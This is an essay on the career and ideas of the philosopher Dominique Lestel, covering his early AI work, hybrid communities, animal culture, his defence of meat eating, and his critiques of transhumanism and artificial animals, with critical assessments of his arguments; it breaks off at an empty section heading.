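# Dominique Lestel: the career and work of a French philosopher of animals and machines

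## From an industrial AI laboratory to the École normale supérieure, 1984–1996

Dominique Lestel (born 1961) is a French philosopher and ethologist who teaches at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris. Most of his books are about animals and the lives that humans share with them. They have been translated into English, Japanese, Korean and several other languages, and in 2014 the journal *Angelaki* devoted a special issue to his work. More recently, Lestel has written about robots and AI, which has brought him new readers. A Paris seminar on AI and philosophy hosted him in October 2025. The hosts' text, AIPHI's *Existential machines* (2025), highlights his argument that the rise of AI, and especially of humanoid robots, should make people reconsider what a human is and what they mean by a living agent. This subject is something of a return for Lestel, since the earliest post on his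 CV is in the AI laboratory of a computer manufacturer.

### Ethology, philosophical ethology and field philosophy

Ethology is the scientific study of animal behaviour. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen gave the discipline its modern form from the 1930s on, largely by watching geese, gulls and sticklebacks in near-natural surroundings. Cognitive ethology, a younger branch, studies what animals know, intend and understand, which was long a risky subject for a scientist. Lestel told the geographer Jean Estebanez, in *Penser les communautés hybrides* (2013), that behaviourism had lain like a lead weight on the Western behavioural sciences until at least the 1980s. He said behaviourists held that animals do not think and run on reflexes and stimuli, and that anyone who thought otherwise was not doing science. This account is a little too uniform, but it conveys the mood in which Lestel started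 out. Researchers in human psychology had begun to discuss mental processes again by around 1960, and Lorenz and Tinbergen were not behaviourists. Still, a young researcher in the mid-1980s could probably discuss the intelligence of a computer program with less embarrassment than the intelligence of an ape.

Philosophical ethology is Lestel's name for his own project, a philosophy of what it is to be alive and to share a life with others, rather than a commentary on what ethologists do. According to Tokyo College's *Dominique LESTEL*, a profile from his stay there as invited professor in 2025, it covers "all actual or potential living agents": animals, plants, fungi and viruses, but also AIs, robots, dolls, puppets, fictional characters, ghosts, angels and extraterrestrials. The list is held together by the claim that people become human through the lives they share with beings that are not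 human, which is central to the project as described in Creative Disturbance's *Dominique Lestel*. A teddy bear is included because children live with it, even though it is not biologically alive. Commentators also use the label more broadly, for other writers on animals such as Vinciane Despret in Belgium and Roberto Marchesini in Italy.

Estebanez introduces Lestel as a *philosophe de terrain*, a field philosopher, meaning one who does philosophy by spending time where the subject matter is. Lestel ran a research programme in the Amazon with the Italian researcher Egle Barone, on how the Teko, a Tupi-Guarani people, share their lives with animals. His later book on machines draws on time in robotics laboratories such as that of Gentiane Venture in Tokyo. An anthropologist might visit the same places, with the first duty of describing the people there accurately. Lestel goes to find out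 which of a philosopher's own concepts, such as "living" or "intelligent", prove inadequate there. His results are harder to check than an anthropologist's, because further observation alone will rarely settle whether a concept needed changing.

### Bull, Boston and Rouen

According to Les presses du réel's *Dominique Lestel*, Lestel was born in Paris. He was in his early twenties when he joined the French computer maker Bull in 1984, and he worked there as a research engineer until 1986, in the AI laboratory of its research centre and in its advanced research division. The engineer Jean Rohmer set up and ran Bull's AI research and later its AI business, and according to an account of his career on Fabula, a French literary-studies website, his teams built some of the largest expert systems in the world. An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as a long list of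 explicit "if this, then that" rules and draws conclusions from them. To build one, engineers ask a specialist, such as a geologist or a doctor, how they reach their decisions, and turn the answers into rules. Much of what the specialist does is left out. If Lestel's time at Bull was at all typical, he saw this firsthand, and it could easily have led him to wonder how the people in an AI laboratory themselves reason.

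He received his doctorate from the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), the Paris graduate school for the social sciences. The Berggruen Institute's *Dominique Lestel* gives no date for it, but he had probably finished by 1987, when he won a postdoctoral fellowship from the Fyssen Foundation, which supports research on cognition in humans and animals. In 1988–89 he was a research associate at Boston University's Center for the Philosophy and History of Science, the only post he held between 1984 and 1994 in anything like a philosophy department. He then spent five years as an associate professor in the psychology department at Rouen before moving to a cognitive science post at the ENS in 1994.

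Estebanez names Bruno Latour and Isabelle Stengers as Lestel's early influences. Latour, a French anthropologist of science, had spent two years in the 1970s in a Californian biology laboratory, observing the researchers as an ethnographer might observe a village. His influence is plain in Lestel's first articles, which treat a laboratory as a place with customs. Stengers is a Belgian philosopher of science who trained as a chemist and takes a close interest in what scientists' own practices require of them. Lestel's teachers also included the elusive philosopher Jin Oshige and the artist Louis Bec, who invented animals and worked out their anatomy and classification as a zoologist would. Bec was a more unusual influence for a future ethologist, because his work made inventing creatures look like a way of studying life. The engineers of artificial life would soon say something similar about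 their programs.

### Cognitive science at the ENS

The ENS, on the rue d'Ulm in Paris, is one of the *grandes écoles*, small and highly selective colleges that exist alongside the French universities. The revolutionary government founded it in 1794 to train teachers. Today it prepares students mainly for research and admits both scientists and humanists, most famously through competitive examinations. Physicists, mathematicians, philosophers and literary scholars work close together, so a few people could start a subject there outside the existing departments.

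According to Creative Disturbance, Lestel introduced the teaching of cognitive science at the ENS in the 1990s with the physicist Jean-Pierre Nadal and the logician Giuseppe Longo. The field studies the mind using psychology, linguistics, neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. Nadal used statistical physics to model networks of neurons, and Longo worked on the mathematical foundations of computation. Lestel came from a psychology department, and before that from industrial AI, with a social scientist's interest in how reasoning works in practice.

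Accounts differ on how much credit belongs to Lestel. AI-PHI's *Steps to an Ethology of Insurrectionary Machines* (2025), the announcement of the Paris talk, credits him with introducing cognitive science to the ENS, without mentioning Nadal or Longo, and calls him a founding member of its department of cognitive studies, the DEC. The SETI Institute's *Dominique Lestel* also calls him a founding member. But according to Daniel Andler's *Academic CV* (2026), Andler, a philosopher, founded and directed the department. Profiles of this kind usually come from the people they describe, so none of them is neutral. They are broadly compatible if Lestel was one of three people who started the courses and one of several founding members of a department that Andler set up and led. Andler had followed a similar route. He was a mathematician who turned to philosophy in the early 1980s, and he was drawn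 towards cognitive science partly by the question of whether AI could mechanise thought.

### Laboratories, ants and artificial life

Most of Lestel's early articles appeared in *Social Science Information*, a bilingual journal for which he also edited special issues and book reviews. The first, in 1989, was on the anthropology of laboratories and the practice of AI. Unlike Latour, who came to the biologists he studied as an outsider, Lestel had been employed in an AI laboratory before he wrote about the practice of AI. AI researchers are an unusual subject for an anthropologist because they make claims about thinking, which can be compared with how they themselves think at work. Lestel was interested in reasoning as something people do in a particular place, among colleagues and instruments. He later pursued this interest in a neuro-embryology laboratory with Benoît Grison.

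Lestel next wrote about ants in "Fourmis cybernétiques et robots-insectes" (Cybernetic ants and insect robots, 1992) and in a 1993 article on "ant-thought" and distributed cognition. The expert systems used in AI reason from a central store of knowledge. No ant has such a store, yet a colony can pick the shorter of two paths to food. Each ant lays a scent and tends to follow the scent of others, and the shorter path collects scent faster because ants complete the trip sooner. Around 1990, roboticists such as Rodney Brooks at MIT were building small insect-like machines that linked sensing directly to movement, also without a central plan. Engineers and insect researchers could learn from each other, and Lestel wrote about the overlap between their fields partly as an ethnographer of the scientists who experimented on ants. In the 1993 article he describes complex reasoning as a "total cognitive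 fact", presumably after the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, for whom a gift could be a "total social fact", at once economic, legal and religious. If reasoning is like that, a psychologist who studies only individuals will miss much of it.

In 1994 Lestel, Grison and the computer scientist Alexis Drogoul applied the approach to evolution. They wrote about reactive agents, simple units of software that respond to what is near them without any model of the whole, and asked what biologists might learn from them about cooperation. The first animals Lestel wrote about at length seem to have been insects, which he came to through robots.

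Research on insect robots was close to artificial life, a field that the American computer scientist Chris Langton named and launched with a workshop in 1987. Its researchers tried to produce lifelike behaviour in software and machines in order to study what Langton called "life as it could be". In Tierra, a well-known program of the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray let short pieces of code copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for computer time. Parasites that Ray had not written soon appeared. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles observes that researchers from computer science and cognitive science easily fell back on a picture of life as information without a body, while others, including the biologist Francisco Varela, did not accept that picture.

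The proceedings of the 1993 European conference on artificial life, held in Brussels, include a paper by Lestel, Bec and Jean-Louis Le Moigne on aesthetics and the "visible characteristics" of living systems. Le Moigne was a systems theorist and a constructivist, meaning he held that people build their knowledge rather than simply discover it. All three were interested in what makes a thing look alive to somebody. Lestel's later reading of the Turing test, in which intelligence is something one party recognises in another, goes back to this paper.

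Lestel also gave a talk in Brussels that year, evidently at the same meeting, proposing that artificial life be understood at the intersection of the history of automata and the history of puppets. By his own account, in a footnote to his *How Machines Force Us to Rethink What It Means to Be Living* (2017), the engineers in the audience rejected the idea because they saw their work as "far more serious than the creation of super-puppets". They probably objected to the puppets rather than the automata. Engineers like that a clockwork duck moves by itself, whereas a puppet needs someone to move it and seems alive because an audience plays along. Comparing artificial life to puppets implies that the people at the keyboard and in front of the screen are part of the performance.

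Lestel is the only witness here, and he was writing twenty-four years later. The engineers may have had a better reason than wounded pride, since Ray's parasites were interesting because nobody had controlled them.

"The Metaphors of Complexity" (1996), Lestel's fullest early statement on artificial life, starts from the claim that computers have given scientists access to phenomena that no existing tradition of description fits, such as programs that modify themselves, adapt and evolve. Researchers describe these phenomena with the words "life", "cognition" and "intelligence", which Lestel treats as metaphors that allow them to talk and think about what is on their screens. He therefore leaves aside whether the programs are really alive, and asks why computer scientists "play" at being biologists and why it matters so much to them that their artefacts should count as part of nature.

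His answer rests on two features of the way they talk. First, they stage parallel histories that the researcher can manipulate or speed up, as Ray could run through many generations of code in a night. Second, they stubbornly try to keep everything human out of the artificial world, because they believe real life can arise there only if that world is sealed. Lestel thinks this turns a playful piece of engineering into a metaphysical programme, "Faustian" in his word, that aims to create every possible form of life. In doing so, artificial life cuts itself off from its richest heritage, its predecessors in the arts.

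This helps to explain the reception in Brussels, since sealing the world excludes puppeteers first. But an engineer could answer that the seal is ordinary good practice. A biologist keeps a culture sterile to know what grew there by itself, and nobody calls that Faustian. That would be a fair but incomplete answer.

 

These programs are never completely sealed off from people, though, because someone had to choose the rules of Tierra and decide to call certain strings of code parasites. Lestel's point still holds in this weaker form. His own position also has a problem, because if no existing tradition has a place for these programs, the history of puppets cannot fully account for them either.

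The artist Simon Penny also wanted to give the field a longer past. His *The Darwin Machine* (1996), first presented as a paper in February 1995, places artificial life among the traditions it grew out of and considers it from an artist's point of view. In June 1995, Stengers spoke to European specialists in artificial life in Granada. She explains in *God's Heart and the Stuff of Life* (2000) that she wanted to address them in a way that was not "critical". The comparison with puppets had come across as critical in Brussels.

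Lestel first published on apes in 1994, in an article on the experiments in which psychologists tried to teach them language. His first book, *Paroles de singes* (1995), is on the same subject. *L'Animalité* came out in 1996, the same year as "The Metaphors of Complexity". It introduced the idea of hybrid communities, groups of humans and other beings who share meaning, interests and affects. By then Lestel had been publishing on AI, robots and artificial life for seven years. The list of selected publications at Tokyo College goes back only to *L'Animalité*, so it doesn't show that he wrote about machines first.

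## The books on animals and the move to the philosophy department, 1996–2014

*L'Animalité*, the book in which Lestel introduced hybrid communities, is subtitled *Essai sur le statut de l'homme* (Essay on the status of the human). Philosophers writing on that subject have usually looked for something that only humans have, such as language or tools, and then argued about whether some animal has it too. Lestel finds this unpromising, and told Estebanez that he would rather ask how far humans and other beings "overflow" onto each other. In his view, humans are the animals that form particularly strong ties with other species. This is presumably why Chrulew, Bussolini and Buchanan, in *The Philosophical Ethology of Dominique Lestel*, say he sees the human as "the most animal of animals".

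### Hybrid communities

A shepherd and a sheepdog are a simple example of a hybrid community, which is formed by shared meaning, interests and affects. Both want the flock kept together, both know what a whistle means, and they are usually fond of each other. The sheep share less of this. Members of a hybrid community need not be equals or benefit equally from it.

When Estebanez suggested that Lestel was talking about links between humans and animals, Lestel disagreed, because a link presupposes beings that exist before they form ties. In a shared life, he said, the relation comes first and the beings develop from it. He borrowed the physiologist Scott Turner's example of some small marine worms that build channels in beach sand, which filter the water for their bodies. To a physiologist, something that filters a body's water is a kidney, so it is hard to say where the worm stops and its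 surroundings begin. Lestel concluded that the environment is the organism.

The idea that relations come first is difficult if taken literally, since something has to exist to enter into a relation. Lestel admitted to Estebanez that how beings enter into relations needs more work. A milder reading treats the claim as one about development. A puppy exists before it meets its owner, but there would be no dogs if some wolves had not lived near people for thousands of years, and those people would have lived differently too. This reading is much easier to defend and is enough for most of what Lestel does with the idea.

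He also prefers to ask what a being can do, and what people can do with it, rather than what it is. Ghosts count as beings by this test, since they influence how people act.

### Two kinds of ethology

Descartes compared animals to clocks, which do some things better than people do without understanding any of them. Lestel complains that many ethologists still work as though this were true, though hardly any would say so today. He calls their approach realist-Cartesian. It is Cartesian because it treats the animal as a mechanism, whether the parts are reflexes, genes or brain circuits. It is realist because it assumes that there is one correct description of the animal, which observers reach by leaving themselves out of it.

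The two assumptions support each other. If researchers admit only what an outsider can record, the animal's own view of its situation will never appear in the results. They tend to design their experiments by the same rule. A rat alone in a bare box with a lever can do little except press it or leave it, so a researcher who concludes that rats are mechanisms is partly describing the limits of the box. Lestel described ethology and comparative psychology to Estebanez as "schizophrenic" disciplines, in which researchers treat a cat as a bundle of reflexes at the laboratory and as one of the family at home. They get into trouble only if they try to see the laboratory cat as they see the one at home. He thinks that mechanists still get most of the jobs and grants, though he gives no figures. He also said that Jane Goodall never held a university post, but she was a visiting professor at Stanford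 in the 1970s.

Lestel calls his alternative bi-constructivist ethology. The "bi" extends the constructivism of his former co-author Le Moigne to animals, so the ethologist interprets an animal that interprets its own surroundings and may well interpret the ethologist too. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll anticipated part of this idea in the early twentieth century, when he described each species as living in its own world of meanings. Lestel finds those worlds too closed, because they leave little room for an animal to learn from another species or to live differently from earlier generations.

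The ape-language experiments, the subject of *Paroles de singes*, show the difference the change makes. In 1966 the psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a young chimpanzee called Washoe in a trailer in Nevada, where her carers used only signs from American Sign Language. She learned well over a hundred. In the 1970s Herbert Terrace tried something similar in New York with a chimpanzee called Nim. At first he thought it had worked, but when he went through the videotapes he found that Nim was largely repeating what his teachers had just signed, usually to get something from them. Terrace concluded in 1979 that Nim could not make a sentence. If the question is whether chimpanzees have language, his conclusion nearly settles it.

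Lestel does not insist that they do. He treats the signs as a tool that apes used among people, and asks what sort of life had to exist before a chimpanzee would sign at all. The psychologists had to feed, amuse and console their animals for years and arrange their own days around them. One of his articles is titled "How Chimpanzees Have Domesticated Humans".

An experimenter would object that this closeness spoiled the evidence. Clever Hans, a Berlin horse that seemed to do sums, turned out in 1907 to be reading tiny movements of the people who questioned him. The experimenter is right about whether apes have grammar, since only strict controls can separate the ape's contribution from the teacher's. But Nim had gone through some sixty teachers, and when Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Page Yeager later compared settings, they found that he signed much more spontaneously in relaxed conversation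 than in drills. So an ape's company does affect what it can do, as Lestel would expect. O'Sullivan and Yeager showed this by ordinary experiment, which suggests that answering Lestel's questions requires less of a break with ordinary methods than he implies.

Matthew Chrulew, an Australian philosopher who has translated and edited Lestel, is sympathetic but sees a danger in setting machines against subjects, because it implies that the animal was a subject all along and that science merely suppressed this. Michel Foucault called the equivalent view of human society the "repressive hypothesis", and thought it missed how power also shapes people into particular kinds of subjects. Animals can be shaped in the same way. A zoo that gives a gorilla puzzles and choices is treating it as a subject, partly to manage it better. Chrulew argues that if ethology is a social science, as Lestel maintains,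 it needs the kind of criticism that other social sciences get. The worry is more serious for Lestel than for most critics of the animal-machine, because he later wanted to admit robots to hybrid communities and so could hardly keep using "machine" as the opposite of "subject".

### Animal cultures

From 1998 Lestel was also a researcher at the Muséum national d'Histoire naturelle, the natural history museum in Paris. He later directed its research group on ethoecology and cognitive ethology, according to the biographical note to his *Ethology, Ethnology, and Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. The group belonged to a laboratory of eco-anthropology and ethnobiology, which suited someone who wanted to study animals with an anthropologist's methods. *Les Origines animales de la culture* appeared in 2001.

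Its thesis is that culture began among animals, and that human cultures share an origin with theirs. The standard example is Imo, a young macaque who started washing sweet potatoes in a stream on the Japanese island of Koshima in 1953, a habit that others in her troop took up. In 1999 Andrew Whiten, Goodall and others compared long-term studies of wild chimpanzees across Africa and listed 39 habits that were common at some sites and missing at others for no obvious ecological reason. If neither genes nor surroundings explain such differences, and the young learn the habits from those around them, the group has traditions. Apes raised in captivity can lack these traditions so completely that people have to teach them how to live in a forest before releasing them.

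Lestel goes further than many biologists would. He holds that an animal with traditions also has to learn how to be a member of its group, and that the group has a history its biology does not determine. He therefore wants ethnographies of animals. The biologist E. O. Wilson had predicted that biology would absorb the social sciences, but Lestel would like the social sciences to expand to include animals.

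Viennet (2009) reports in *Animal, animalité, devenir-animal* that Lestel holds that animals have become subjects because "the most modern scientific work" leaves us no choice, not because of popular sentiment. This argument is awkward for him, because the researchers who documented these traditions mostly recorded behaviour from outside and compared sites, much as a realist would. If their results are so compelling, realist ethology can't be as blind as he says. The results also left some choice about how to interpret them. The psychologist Bennett Galef pointed out that potato-washing spread slowly enough for each macaque to have learned it more or less alone.

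The evidence for chimpanzees is stronger, and Lestel's view that animals have culture is now largely accepted. He told Estebanez in 2012 that, ten years earlier, a thesis jury had told one of his students, who worked on orangutans, that talk of animal culture was not serious. By 2012 he thought most ethologists would accept some version of the idea. Comparing field sites is unlikely to settle whether having traditions makes animals subjects.

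### Individuals, persons and friends

Freud thought that Copernicus, Darwin and psychoanalysis had each wounded human self-love. Lestel adds a fourth wound, the discovery that humans are not the only subjects. In *L'Animal singulier* (2004) he asks how some of these other subjects become individuals or even persons.

For Lestel, any animal is a subject in a weak sense, since it acts on its own account. It becomes an individual when it has a history of its own, beyond those of its species and group, which is why he is interested in animal biographies. Washoe, a chimpanzee who belonged to a household that used sign language, had such a history, and people who knew her could recount particular things that had happened to her. An animal becomes a person when its life is closely tied to others who name it, tell stories about it and expect things of it, and it responds in its own way. Lestel calls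 this stronger kind of subject "heteronomous", meaning that it owes part of what it is to others. A person in this sense has no special ingredient, such as a soul or a certain level of intelligence, that a scientist could test for.

This view has a difficult implication for a hen in a shed with thirty thousand others. Nobody tells stories about her, so on this view she is not a person, though she might have become one in somebody's yard. Lestel could say that factory farming takes that chance from her, among other things. That seems right, but it assumes that she was owed the chance, and an account of how animals become persons doesn't explain why she would be.

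*Les Amis de mes amis* (2007), on friendship with animals, draws on the American ecologist Paul Shepard, who held that the human mind evolved in the company of wild animals and still needs them. If Shepard is right, extinctions also harm the people who remain. Lestel already worried in this book that people might come to prefer artificial animals. Shepard's idea seems hard to test. The sociologist Jocelyne Porcher makes a similar claim, and Utria (2015) responds in *La « viande heureuse »* that city dwellers who live without animals are not subhuman. Lestel is more careful about death, stressing how little anyone knows about how animals understand it.

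### The move to philosophy

Tokyo College lists Lestel in cognitive science at the ENS from 1994 to 2001 and in philosophy from 2012, with no ENS post in between. He probably kept his lectureship throughout, while also working at the museum, and philosophy became his main department in 2012. The department of cognitive studies, which counts him as a founding member, dates from about 2001, so he was still there when the first entry ends. The author's note to Lestel (2011), in *The Posture of the Human Exception*, already places him in the philosophy department as well. His American publisher still listed him under cognitive science in 2016.

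In 2011 Lestel also joined the Husserl Archives, a Paris research centre named after the founder of phenomenology, the study of experience as people live it. He told Estebanez that he was trying to develop a concrete, ecological and evolutionary phenomenology of the field there. In the philosophy department he taught the philosophy of hybrid communities. Part of the course was on Shepard and Val Plumwood, who were still unknown in France. Plumwood was an Australian philosopher who survived a crocodile attack in 1985 and later wrote about being prey. She argued that everything alive is food for something, and criticised vegans who think it degrading to be food. Lestel had just published a book that made a similar argument in a much ruder tone.

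### The dispute over meat

Lestel published *L'animal est l'avenir de l'homme* in 2010 and *Apologie du carnivore* in 2011. Hollis Taylor (2011), in *The Bioethics of Reciprocity*, describes the first as "practical philosophy". The English translation of the second, *Eat This Book*, came out in 2016, the date on its copyright page. Tokyo College gives 2014, but a note to an extract that Lestel published that year describes the translation as forthcoming.

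*Eat This Book* (Lestel, 2016) criticises the "ethical vegetarian", who thinks that eating meat is evil and wants everyone to stop. Lestel does not object to people who avoid meat for their health or because they dislike it. His example is a 1996 defence of vegetarianism by the American philosopher John Lawrence Hill. He is suspicious of Hill's position because it seems to have great advantages and no drawbacks. He calls this an "ethical miracle" and looks for the drawbacks.

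He finds the first among plants. The botanist Anthony Trewavas has described how dodder, a parasitic plant, wraps itself around a possible host and within an hour "decides" whether to stay. Lestel argues that if plants pursue interests of their own, vegetarians who eat them with a clear conscience are ranking living beings, which they accuse carnivores of doing. He asks whether vegetarians would eat a cow that biotechnology had made incapable of feeling.

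This argument doesn't apply to most vegetarians. Peter Singer, the best known of them, argues that equal suffering should count equally, whoever suffers, and one can accept that while doubting that carrots suffer. Dodder responds well to its surroundings, but that doesn't amount to feeling pain. If plants did suffer, that would be a reason to eat them rather than meat, because a cow eats far more plants in its life than its meat could replace in our diet.

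Lestel argues that vegans share the humanist belief in human exceptionalism. Humanists set people above animals and vegans forbid people to kill them, but both put humans in a category of their own. Nobody calls a panther speciesist for not eating other panthers, so he sees no reason to say it of a person who eats cows and spares humans. He also thinks that eating meat literally makes people more animal, since the animal's flesh becomes theirs. In the extract he translated with Hollis Taylor, he accuses vegans, who refuse this, of "a posture of apartheid".

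Utria names Lestel as a target, but the article's best reply is to Francis Wolff, another philosopher at the ENS, who had argued that giving the wolf a right to live takes that right away from the lamb. Utria answers that the lamb has no right against the wolf, because a wolf can no more act morally than a falling rock can, but that the lamb does have a right against humans who can act morally. Utria thus concedes to Lestel that humans are an exception, but denies that this gives them any licence to kill. People already hold each other to standards they don't apply to lions, which kill cubs.

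Lestel expects critics to compare him with the social Darwinists, who also drew lessons for people from the struggle for life. He answers that the social Darwinists wanted to regulate social behaviour, whereas he is talking about metabolism, and that vegans reject something fundamental to all living beings. But many living beings are not predators, and human metabolism doesn't require meat. Utria cites the American Dietetic Association, which considers a well-planned vegan diet nutritionally adequate.

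Lestel proposes replacing vegetarianism with an ethical carnivorism, inspired partly by Native American traditions, in which people eat meat with humility and in recognition of what they owe to animals. He thinks they must actually eat it, because acknowledging the debt in principle is not enough. He condemns factory farming and thinks ending it depends more on politics than on personal diets. *Animal Studies*, a survey in *The Year's Work in Critical and Cultural Theory*, reviews the book at length. It calls the ethical vegetarian a "strawman" whom Lestel can identify with no major thinker, and finds his use of indigenous traditions superficial. Angus Taylor (2020), in *Review of Dominique Lestel's Eat This Book*, also thinks the case is logically unsound, but expects the "circle of life" to keep its appeal. Sciences Humaines' *Apologie du carnivore* is friendlier, but has reservations about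 Lestel's description of cruelty as a law of life, because people hardly feel cruel when they slice a sausage.

The reviewer in *Animal Studies* suggests that Lestel may be defending a view he does not hold in order to unsettle readers who hold theirs too easily, since the book opens with a line from Kierkegaard in praise of irony. That could well be true of his suggestion that "nonreligious federal theocracies" might help, but it is less plausible for the main thesis, which he has repeated seriously elsewhere. Brett Buchanan, who knows Lestel's work well, is quoted on the publisher's page for *Eat This Book* as finding the book comical "yet always serious in its defense of meat eating".

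In practice the two sides agree about most of the meat on sale, since Lestel's ethical carnivore would have to refuse nearly everything from a factory farm. They disagree about the rest. Utria points out that farmers on small traditional farms also mutilate animals and send them to slaughter.

The American philosopher Gary Steiner, an opponent of Lestel's position, translated the book into English. He had argued for strict veganism in the *New York Times* in 2009. He and Gary Francione, a legal scholar who wants to abolish all use of animals, edit the series in which the translation appeared.

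### The *Angelaki* issue

Chrulew, Buchanan and the sociologist Jeffrey Bussolini had introduced English readers to the rest of his work two years earlier, in the September 2014 issue of *Angelaki*, the first in a series on philosophical ethology. Until then, *Social Science Information* had been the only journal to translate his essays. The *Angelaki* issue contains translated texts on hybrid communities, animal cultures and the animal subject, a chapter from the meat book, and an interview that Chrulew had begun with Lestel in Sydney in 2011. Routledge republished the issue as a book in 2017. In 2025 Tokyo College still listed the four earlier books as forthcoming or in press in English, so *Eat This Book*, the least typical of the five, was the only one available in full in English.

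## Transhumanism, artificial animals and the human future, 2010–2022

In 2010 Lestel published two books about the human future, *L'animal est l'avenir de l'homme* and the much stranger *Journey to the end of the species*, written with Thierry Bardini, a sociologist at the University of Montreal who writes about the history of cyberculture. Bardini and Lestel (2010) write in their introduction that we became human by accident and will stop being human "by defiance". They pretend to have deciphered a computer copy of a *Guide to Singular Metamorphoses*, damaged by mushrooms and found in a 1973 Oldsmobile in a wood near Québec. In the *Guide*, an unidentified intelligence comments on fragments of the history of the post-human, a being that succeeds present humans or has changed too much to count as one. In this fiction, the Singularity, the moment when machines overtake human intelligence,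 has already happened, and Homo sapiens is now only a default state that anyone who can should leave.

Bardini and Lestel are cheerful about all this and even propose ways of creating humanity's successors. But they claim to have found these proposals in a car, so it is hard to treat them as the two men's own views. A year later, writing in his own name, Lestel was much gloomier about where technology was taking people.

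### Technology and the break with nature

In *Emerging Hybrids, Biodiversity & Human Future* (2011), Lestel traces humans' troubled relationship with nature to a Greek myth. Epimetheus handed out abilities to the animals and forgot humans, so his brother Prometheus gave them fire and the arts to compensate. Lestel thinks commentators have missed that technology in this myth is humans' revenge on the animals as well as their way of ceasing to be animals. He then sketches a history in which Europeans first separate themselves from nature, then enslave it, and finally set out to eliminate it.

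Nicolas Malebranche, a priest who took up Descartes's idea of the animal-machine later in the seventeenth century, has a larger part in this history than Descartes. He argued that animals cannot suffer, because suffering is a punishment for sin and animals have not sinned. He concluded that anyone who pities a howling dog has let their senses fool them. Lestel thinks this last step does the most harm, because it teaches people to distrust what they plainly feel.

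Norbert Wiener developed cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, out of wartime research. It gave engineers a way to build the animal-machine. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist Grey Walter made small wheeled "tortoises" that steered towards light. In Lestel's view, people who had cut themselves off from animals made such machines because they wanted company, and wanted it to be easier to manage than a live animal.

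This account oversimplifies history. Western technology includes the beehive and the sheepfold, and people who did not know the Prometheus myth have also destroyed species. The Polynesians who settled New Zealand around 1300 hunted the moa to extinction within about two centuries.

Lestel calls Western technology "autistic", a careless use of the medical word, by which he means that it is closed to other living beings. He also calls it "paranoid", because people who no longer communicate with their surroundings come to find them threatening. He sees this paranoia in the fear of machines, from *Frankenstein* to the Singularity, which he says researchers expect around 2030. His explanation doesn't show that these fears are mistaken, and in the same essay he calls them "more relevant than ever". He mainly disagrees with people such as the cyberneticist Kevin Warwick, who conclude that humans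 can only keep up with intelligent machines by merging with them. Lestel argues that people could still choose another kind of technology, not that the machines will fall short.

### Turkle's turtle

Lestel worries less about clever machines than that people might come to prefer artificial animals, a possibility he had already raised in *Les Amis de mes amis*. They would then hardly notice when the living ones disappeared. His main evidence is an anecdote in which the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle met adolescents at the Orlando zoo who found artificial turtles more alive than real ones.

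Turkle tells the story differently in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007). Over Thanksgiving 2005, she took her 14-year-old daughter to a Darwin exhibition at the American Museum of Natural History in New York, where a live Galápagos turtle lay motionless in a cage at the entrance. Her daughter said, "They could have used a robot." Turkle asked other visitors whether they cared that the turtle was alive. A ten-year-old would have preferred a robot because the turtle's water looked dirty. A twelve-year-old thought the turtle did too little to need to be alive, which upset her father. Turkle's account does not mention a robot turtle, and no child in it says that one would be more alive.

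The reference to Orlando comes from another anecdote. In *Diary* (2006), a piece for the *London Review of Books*, Turkle writes that the first visitors to Disney's Animal Kingdom complained that its live animals were less "realistic" than the mechanical ones elsewhere at Disney World. The live crocodiles mostly kept to themselves. In the same piece, a six-year-old calls his Furby, a talking toy, "more alive than a Tamagotchi", but he is comparing it with another toy. Lestel seems to have combined these stories.

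Even the accurate version is weak evidence, because Turkle spoke to an unknown number of people in a queue about one animal that wasn't moving. Evans and Moore point out in *Is There a Turtle in this Text?* that the daughter may have wanted a robot out of concern for the turtle, which could then have stayed at home. Turkle partly concedes this in the earlier version, where she describes her daughter as concerned for the imprisoned animal. BBC Science Focus' *The robots are coming for your job… if you're a dolphin* describes a robot dolphin, Delle, based on the same idea. Its makers want it to replace captive dolphins in aquariums. People can prefer Delle to a dolphin in a tank without preferring robot dolphins to real ones in general.

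A direct comparison would be better evidence. In 2009 the psychologist Gail Melson and her colleagues reported on 72 children who had played with both a robot dog and a live one. More of them credited the live dog with feelings and moral standing, though most also credited the robot with some of these.

Turkle's research does support a weaker claim, that people become attached to machines very easily. She describes a 2001 study in which a developer showed thirty children, one at a time, that the robot Cog was a long list of instructions on a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for its attention again. Lestel calls such machines "emotional traps". Turkle objects to robots that say "I love you" without understanding it. Lestel, who later became far more welcoming to robots, holds people responsible instead, and argues that they should not weaken the meaning of love to let a primitive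 machine into their lives.

He also suggests, as a "quite terrifying" hypothesis, that the teenagers' preference is an evolutionary adaptation to a world with few animals left. But in biology, an adaptation is an inherited trait that spreads because its carriers have more surviving children, and a change of taste within one generation doesn't fit that definition. The children may just not know what they are missing. Lestel cites surveys in the American Southwest by Gary Paul Nabhan, who found that more than half of the children had never spent over half an hour in a natural place.

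### Transhumanists and connective technologies

Transhumanism is the movement to use technology to take humans beyond their biological limits. Lestel claims that animals are absent from its literature. He credits the biologist Lynn Margulis with noticing the same gap in *Star Trek*, whose crews travel with almost no other species. People on a long space journey would need many organisms just to recycle their waste. Lestel says transhumanists never think about animals, even to decide that they can do without them.

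That isn't true as it stands. The Transhumanist Declaration, first drafted in 1998, calls for the well-being of all sentient beings, including animals, and the British transhumanist David Pearce has argued since the 1990s for using biotechnology to end suffering in the wild. Lestel had some chance to learn this, since the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre with close ties to transhumanism, lists a June 2010 interview with him and his museum laboratory about transhumanism and "transanimalism". He could still say that Pearce treats animals as patients rather than as companions. Pearce wants to abolish predation, which Lestel was then defending as part of being alive.

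Lestel considers three responses to the ecological crisis and rejects them all. Doing nothing is suicidal. More technology of the same kind would detach people further from the world they are trying to save. Giving up technology would mean going back to a largely imaginary Eden, and most people would refuse. He instead proposes "connective" technologies, which bring people closer to nature. His examples are mostly indigenous techniques, such as shamans' ways of dealing with spirits, but they also include meditation. He wants Westerners to take these seriously as technologies rather than as folklore.

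Lestel doesn't describe a connective device or say how to recognise one. A good Western example would have been the album of humpback whale songs that the biologist Roger Payne released in 1970, which helped turn the public against whaling. Some of the recordings came from a US Navy engineer's underwater microphones off Bermuda. If equipment like that can connect people with whales, the origin of a technology matters less than Lestel suggests.

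### Zoo-futurism

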